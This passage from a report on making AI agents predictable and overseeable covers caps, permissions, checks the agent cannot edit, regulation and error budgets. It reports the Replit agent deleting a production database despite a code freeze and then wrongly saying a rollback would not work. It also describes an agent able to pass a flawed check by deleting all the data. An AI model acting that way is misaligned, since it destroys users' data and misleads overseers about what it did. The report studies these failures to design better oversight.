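| Another person finishes it | 6 minutes | 6 minutes, plus the wait for the other person |
| The reviewer resumes it when no new task is waiting | 17 minutes | 201 minutes |
| It goes to the back of the queue and the reviewer resumes it | 51 minutes | 175 minutes |
| It goes to the back of the queue and the reviewer starts again | Grows without limit | Never finished |

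If the reviewer resumes the review later, utilisation returns to 83%, because the cap has only postponed the work. Short reviews still benefit, but long ones are delayed. If the reviewer starts again each time, the cap stops every long review at 20 minutes again, so the backlog grows indefinitely. These figures also assume that a reviewer can pick up an interrupted review without losing time.

The overseer could instead automatically approve or reject any task whose review is unfinished. Automatic approval would let through the tasks that take longest to check, which may be the ones that most need a full review. Automatic rejection is safer, but it wastes the agent's work and the 20 minutes already spent on the review.

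#### Stopping an agent partway through

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if a task needs more time than one run allows and every run starts from scratch, the agent will never finish it, however many runs it gets. Their system therefore reserves part of the time limit for a handoff note. With a limit of 20 minutes and a reserve of two, the agent works for 18 minutes and then has two minutes to record what it has done. If a person uses the emergency stop, the run ends at once and the agent leaves no note.

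Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a system half-changed, and leaving a note does not repair it. If an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 600, other programs may find some customers in the old database and some in the new one. The developer can avoid this by having the agent work on a copy, or by using a database transaction, which applies either all of the changes or none.

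Caps also cut off useful work, since many of the most expensive coding runs in Bai and colleagues' study succeeded.

### Permissions and the Replit database

Limits on time and money don't limit harm, because one quick, cheap command can destroy a lot of data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

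Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". According to the agent's output, the deletion took seconds, so ordinary caps on steps, time or spending would probably not have prevented it.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that nothing in the software enforced it. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to change production data, the same command would have failed. Replit later introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

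Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. That error is a reason to distrust its other statements about the incident, including its explanation that it had "panicked". An overseer needs records kept by other software to establish what an agent did.

Permissions cannot prevent all harm, because some tasks require access that can cause it. An agent that updates customer records must be able to write to them, so it can also write something wrong. Narrower permissions can still limit the damage. If payment software lets an agent issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to $100 each, wrong refunds cannot cost more than $2,000 a day. Unlike a cap on model spending, this limits the harm directly, but someone has to identify each kind of harmful action beforehand.

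### Checks the agent cannot edit

An agent can stay within all its limits and still wrongly report success. *Bounded Loops* therefore divides each step of a task into three parts: a worker that attempts the step, an independent check that determines whether the result is acceptable, and a budget that limits the number of attempts. The agent cannot change the check's code or reference data, and the check examines the result instead of the agent's description of it. If the agent alters a protected file, the system stops the run.

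The system also handles faulty output differently from a faulty check. If the agent produces an unreadable file, the check rejects it and the agent can try again. If the check's own reference file is unreadable, another attempt would not help, so the run stops with an error.

#### The maximum number of attempts

When a step fails because of a problem in an earlier one, the system can send the work back for repair. The earlier step and everything that depends on it then run again, with their allowed attempts restored.

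Resetting repair allowances can create an endless loop. Suppose a testing step and a security review can each send code back to the programming step, and each has its own repair allowance. If every repair resets the allowances of all later steps, a failed test restores the security review's allowance and a failed security review restores the testing step's. The two can then keep sending the code back forever without either running out of repairs.

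Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with one repair budget for the whole run, which nothing resets. (Separate allowances would also run out eventually if repairs never restored them, so the essential point is that nothing refills the count.) If step v may make m_v attempts in each round and the run may have R repairs, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

Five steps with three attempts each allow 15 attempts per round. Two repairs allow at most three rounds, so the maximum is 45 attempts. An overseer can calculate this before the run starts. If software also limits each attempt to $2, the run cannot cost more than $90. The run will usually use fewer attempts than the maximum, since a repair often repeats only some of the steps.

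The bound holds only if every attempt ends, so each attempt needs its own limit. It also excludes time spent waiting for human approval, which depends on the reviewer's queue. The system lets a check finish after the time limit has passed, because an interrupted check gives no verdict. By default, the check may take as long as the run itself is allowed, so a run with a one-hour limit can last two hours.

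#### When the checks fail

A check may be flawed even if the agent cannot edit it. One of the catalogue's tasks was to correct a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, even though the instructions forbade this.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faults in the catalogue's checks, all in code that had passed review. In 34 cases a check accepted bad work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In two cases a check rejected good work, and in 11 it gave an inconclusive result for work it should have rejected. Their discussion often treats the 47 as checks that missing content could satisfy, although this breakdown is more varied.

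After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results. The same checks then accepted 14 of 60 results (23%) with new kinds of damage, such as documents with all the required headings but no text beneath them. The first test had therefore shown only that the checks could catch the kinds of damage used to improve them.

Allowing more attempts makes a weak check worse. If a check wrongly accepts bad work with probability α, and an agent submits bad work m times, the chance that at least one submission passes is

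1 − (1 − α)^m

if the check's errors are independent. When α is 5%, this is 14% for three attempts and 40% for ten. An overseer who raises the attempt limit to give the agent a better chance of success also gives it more chances to pass with bad work.

*Bounded Loops* doesn't compare its design with other frameworks, so it doesn't show that the design works better. The evidence with real agents is also limited. Four agents each did four tasks, and all 16 runs passed on the first attempt, so the tasks were too easy to test how the limits affect a struggling agent.

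### Deterministic inference

Making the model deterministic removes some differences between runs but does not restrict what the agent does. A deterministic agent that deletes a database will delete it again under identical conditions. If a web page it reads or a date changes, the agent may behave differently.

The main benefit of a deterministic model is that investigators can reproduce a failure, provided that they have also saved the tools' responses. They can also retrace a past run without a deterministic model if they recorded it. XPerf, the testing software that Wang and colleagues built to compare model servers, records the text that goes into and comes out of each model call, and can make a server reproduce the recorded output exactly. But a recording cannot show what the agent would have done with a different instruction. With a deterministic model, an investigator can change one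 sentence of the instruction, run the task again and be confident that any difference came from that change rather than chance.

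## Predictability as a condition for deployment

Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft want safety software to behave the same way every time. Rules for other technologies rely more on forecasts of a system's effects or on limits on what it can do.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

In its guidance on digital safety systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists "deterministic behavior" as one of four fundamental principles, alongside redundancy, independence, and diversity with defence in depth. The NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), a draft for the staff who review designs, applies the principle to timing. Engineers work out how quickly the system must respond to protect the reactor, then divide that time among the system's parts. If a shutdown has to begin within 500 milliseconds, for example, they might allow 100 for the sensor, 150 for communication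 and 150 for computation, leaving 100 to spare. A watchdog timer raises an error if a cycle of computation takes too long.

The draft lists "non-deterministic computation" among risky practices that "should be avoided", but an applicant can still propose such a practice by describing how it will control the risk. Unpredictable delays must not be able to impede a protective action. By that standard, an AI agent could write maintenance reports but could not sit between a sensor and the shutdown system.

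Determinism doesn't protect against a shared flaw, since identical computers will all fail on the same input. Separate guidance from the NRC (2024) therefore covers how a plant would perform if a common cause made its digital systems fail.

Standards for flight-critical software also require deterministic behaviour, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Aviation regulators set failure targets by severity. For large aircraft, the usual limits are about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure per 10 million and one catastrophic failure per billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that engineers can derive the last figure by dividing the limit for all systems together, one accident per 10 million hours, by the 100 potentially fatal failure conditions on a typical large aircraft. Adding up the probabilities of the individual failures gives an upper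 limit on the total risk even if the failures are correlated.

Testing alone cannot confirm rates this low, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also applies a "no-single-failure requirement", under which no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes exceptions that are especially relevant to agents. For some cabin safety equipment, the FAA accepts particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of the relevant failures. Certain brake failures, whose frequency and outcome are also impossible to determine, fall under a separate rule that allows a single failure to at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. Nobody can list all the conditions agents will meet either, so a limit on harm may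 be more practical than a target probability.

### Autonomous weapons

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that unpredictable ones "should be expressly ruled out", meaning those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The reason is that the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a commander cannot do this without foreseeing the weapon's effects.

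The ICRC's standard is about whether people can predict what a weapon will do, not whether it does the same thing every time. Artillery can meet the standard even though shells scatter, because a gunner knows roughly how far they scatter. A weapon that always chose the same target in the same circumstances would fail the standard if nobody understood how it chose.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". The weapon must also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions; if it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. The directive does not prohibit unpredictable weapons as a class, but its limits on time and area still help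 if a weapon behaves differently than testing predicted.

### The EU AI Act and US rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", so they need to know what performance to expect.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with no numerical minimum, and requires systems to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This most naturally means that a system must maintain its level of performance, not that repeated runs must give the same result. An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks every month might therefore comply even if it succeeded on different tasks each time. A stricter reading is possible, because the article also requires resilience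 to "errors, faults or inconsistencies".

These duties cover only high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and they do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, try to turn Article 14 into an engineering test. They start from a principle of cybernetics, that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to correct. In their notation, oversight is adequate if

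H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied something is, A is the agents' behaviour, and O is the overseers' responses. The right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which can never exceed H(O). Every arrangement therefore satisfies the inequality, even one in which the overseers ignore the agents completely, because the right-hand side is then zero.

A second, more useful version of the test requires that human capacity, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automatic triage, at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. An organisation could fail this test, and more predictable agents would make it easier to pass. However, Telukunta and colleagues concede that this variety is hard to estimate in production. The share of reviews that people finish in time is much easier to measure.

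US rules are less developed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) reports that federal bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six AI companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether those standards will cover variation between runs, but the phrase "internal controls" suggests rules for how companies manage themselves rather than for how agents behave.

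### Proposed thresholds for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a restricted trial to real work. The minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy. Princeton University's submission to the US government adds that an agent handling customers' money should have to score higher than an internal research assistant. The researchers ask for at least 99.9% reliability in high-stakes autonomous work, but otherwise leave the numbers to whoever deploys the agent.

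Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, so a minimum consistency score would partly duplicate a minimum accuracy score. For example, any agent with 95% accuracy would pass a consistency threshold of 0.8.

#### Profiles for financial firms

Hsu and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for banks and other financial firms. Their paper is a working draft for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former acting head of a US bank regulator. Each agent would have a profile stating how autonomously it works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Each profile would cover only one deployment, because the same product is riskier with access to live accounts than in a sandbox.

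Before testing starts, the firm sets "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average performance. For example, the floors for a coding agent that may propose changes but not merge them include no attempted catastrophic actions and no unrecoverable tool failures. If the agent fails a safety floor, the firm cannot issue the profile.

This avoids hiding a severe failure in an average, but a floor of zero failures is easier to meet in a smaller test. An agent that attempts a catastrophic action once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 runs. Hsu and colleagues would require the test plan to specify the number of runs, but they don't say how many are enough.

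The scheme also checks whether human oversight is real. If a firm says that a person approves every important action, its logs should show reviewers taking time, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If they accept everything by reflex, the scheme classifies the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

Evidence can come from the firm's documents, the firm's own tests or an independent assessor's tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest level among its four parts, so an independent test of the agent's actions cannot make up for untested controls. This rule is sensible, although profiles have not yet been shown to predict real incidents.

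#### Service-level agreements

Suppliers and customers could also write predictability into a contract. A service-level objective (SLO) is a measurable target, such as "99% of runs finish within ten minutes", and a service-level agreement is a set of targets that a supplier promises to meet. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a language for writing these agreements so that software can process them. Each measure can include an uncertainty value, because an agent's behaviour varies.

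Their example requires the wait for the first token to average under one second over the last ten messages. Nine waits of 0.1 seconds and one of 9 seconds would meet this target, because they average 0.99 seconds. A customer who cares about long delays would need a target for a high percentile or for the longest wait.

AgentSLA can also measure drift by subtracting the average over the previous period from the average over the latest one. This detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If the wait grows by 0.01 seconds per period, each comparison shows only that small increase, even though the wait grows by a second over 100 periods. Comparing each period with a fixed baseline as well would reveal the trend.

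### Error budgets

Engineers who run large websites treat the misses that an SLO permits as an error budget. While some of it remains, they can release new features. Once they have spent it, they usually work on stability instead. Telukunta and colleagues extend this to agents' decisions:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

An agent's error budget is the number of misses its target allows. A 99.5% target over 20,000 decisions allows 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 misses. One proposal is to adjust the agent's autonomy to the remaining budget. The agent may do more alone while plenty remains, returns to human review as the budget runs low, and gains no further autonomy once the budget is used up.

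Telukunta and colleagues put policy breaches, actions outside the agent's remit and cost overruns into the same budget. The formula counts every miss equally, so a cost overrun that does $50 of harm would count as much as a data leak that does $100,000.

| | Misses | Budget used | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month with cost overruns only | 100 | 100% | $5,000 |
| Month with data leaks only | 10 | 10% | $1,000,000 |

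The rule would stop the agent from gaining autonomy after the first month but allow it after the second, when the agent did 200 times as much harm. Telukunta and colleagues mention a dashboard that separates kinds of violation, but displaying them separately doesn't help if they all count against one budget.

A better approach is to set a separate failure limit for each level of severity, as aviation does. The company could allow 100 cost overruns but aim for no more than one leak per million decisions. An agent that met the target for leaks would have at most a 2% chance of causing one in 20,000 decisions, so a single leak would be a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

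#### Variance and the budget

An agent whose failures vary more from month to month also needs a lower average failure rate to stay within the same budget. An agent that averages 100 misses a month will exceed a budget of 100 in nearly half of all months. To stay within the budget in 95% of months, it can average no more than about 85 misses if they occur independently. If they come in batches of ten, perhaps because one fault affects ten copies of the agent at once, it can average only about 62.

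A fixed budget therefore penalises variance even when every failure does the same harm. This penalty is reasonable if simultaneous failures are harder to repair than scattered ones. Otherwise, the budget may restrict a good agent without any benefit.

#### Misses nobody finds

An error budget can count only the misses that someone detects. Suppose an agent is allowed 100 misses in 20,000 decisions but makes 150, and only human review can find them. If people review every decision and catch every miss, the agent exceeds its budget. If they review only half the decisions, they find about 75 misses, and the agent appears to be within budget. More autonomy can therefore lead to less review, fewer recorded misses and still more autonomy.

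A company can avoid this by checking a random sample of decisions however much autonomy the agent has. In a sample of 2,000, this agent would average 15 misses, while its target allows 10. One month's sample gives only a rough estimate, so the company should combine samples from several months before it expands the agent's autonomy.

Telukunta and colleagues studied incidents, software tools and companies' published practices. They did not test whether adjusting autonomy to an error budget reduces failures.

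### Objections to thresholds

#### Gaming and luck

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. An agent can also pass a reliability test by luck. If the threshold is 90 successes on 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 88% has a 33% chance of passing. If its developer can submit five slightly different versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%.

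Limiting the number of submissions and requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed the threshold both make this harder. Hsu and colleagues propose independent assessors, and a hidden set of tests that changes over time for comparisons between firms. They acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that only pilots can show whether the safeguards are strong enough.

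#### Model updates

A supplier can replace the model behind an agent soon after the agent passes its tests. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a profile lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires new tests after changes to a weapon's software to check that safety features still work.

Retesting after every update is practical for common failures but seldom for very rare ones, because ruling those out can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

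To guard against rare and severe failures, companies can rely more on limits outside the model, which still hold when the model changes. Hsu and colleagues propose separate profiles for platforms on which companies build many agents. These profiles would cover only how well the platform contains its agents. A new model would not necessarily invalidate that evidence, but a flaw in the platform would invalidate the profile of every agent built on it.

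#### Premature release

A high reliability score may encourage a company to release an agent too early. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users do not want. They say reliability should be necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and that companies still need human oversight, sandboxed testing and monitoring.

A company under commercial pressure may treat passing a predictability threshold as permission to deploy. The threshold is safer if the rule also states what passing allows. For example, an agent that passes might be allowed only a trial with 100 customers and a low spending limit, and wider deployment would require further evidence from that trial.

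#### Excluding a safer system

A strict rule could also keep out an agent that would do less harm than the people it replaces. Suppose human staff make mistakes in 2% of 20,000 claims and an agent makes them in 0.5%, but the agent's mistakes are scattered and nobody can predict them. Banning the agent for inconsistency would mean 400 mistakes instead of 100. If the mistakes are equally serious and equally easy to correct, the ban does more harm than good. Human decisions vary too, so holding only the agent to a standard of consistency would be unfair.

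The strongest reply is that mistakes are often not equally serious. If one agent error in 100 costs $100,000 and every other error, by the agent or by staff, costs $100, the agent's 100 mistakes cost about $110,000, while the staff's 400 cost $40,000. In this case the rare expensive error, rather than the agent's inconsistency, justifies the ban. Limiting the size of each payment might prevent that error and keep most of the agent's advantage.

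Regulators can also restrict a system instead of banning it, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways. This is harder when failures are scattered across many situations.

Having no standard is also risky. Hsu and colleagues argue that regulators will probably respond with crude rules that also block useful agents if a serious incident at a bank forces them to act before a shared framework exists. Their prediction is speculative, but it is a reason to agree on thresholds early and revise them as evidence comes in.
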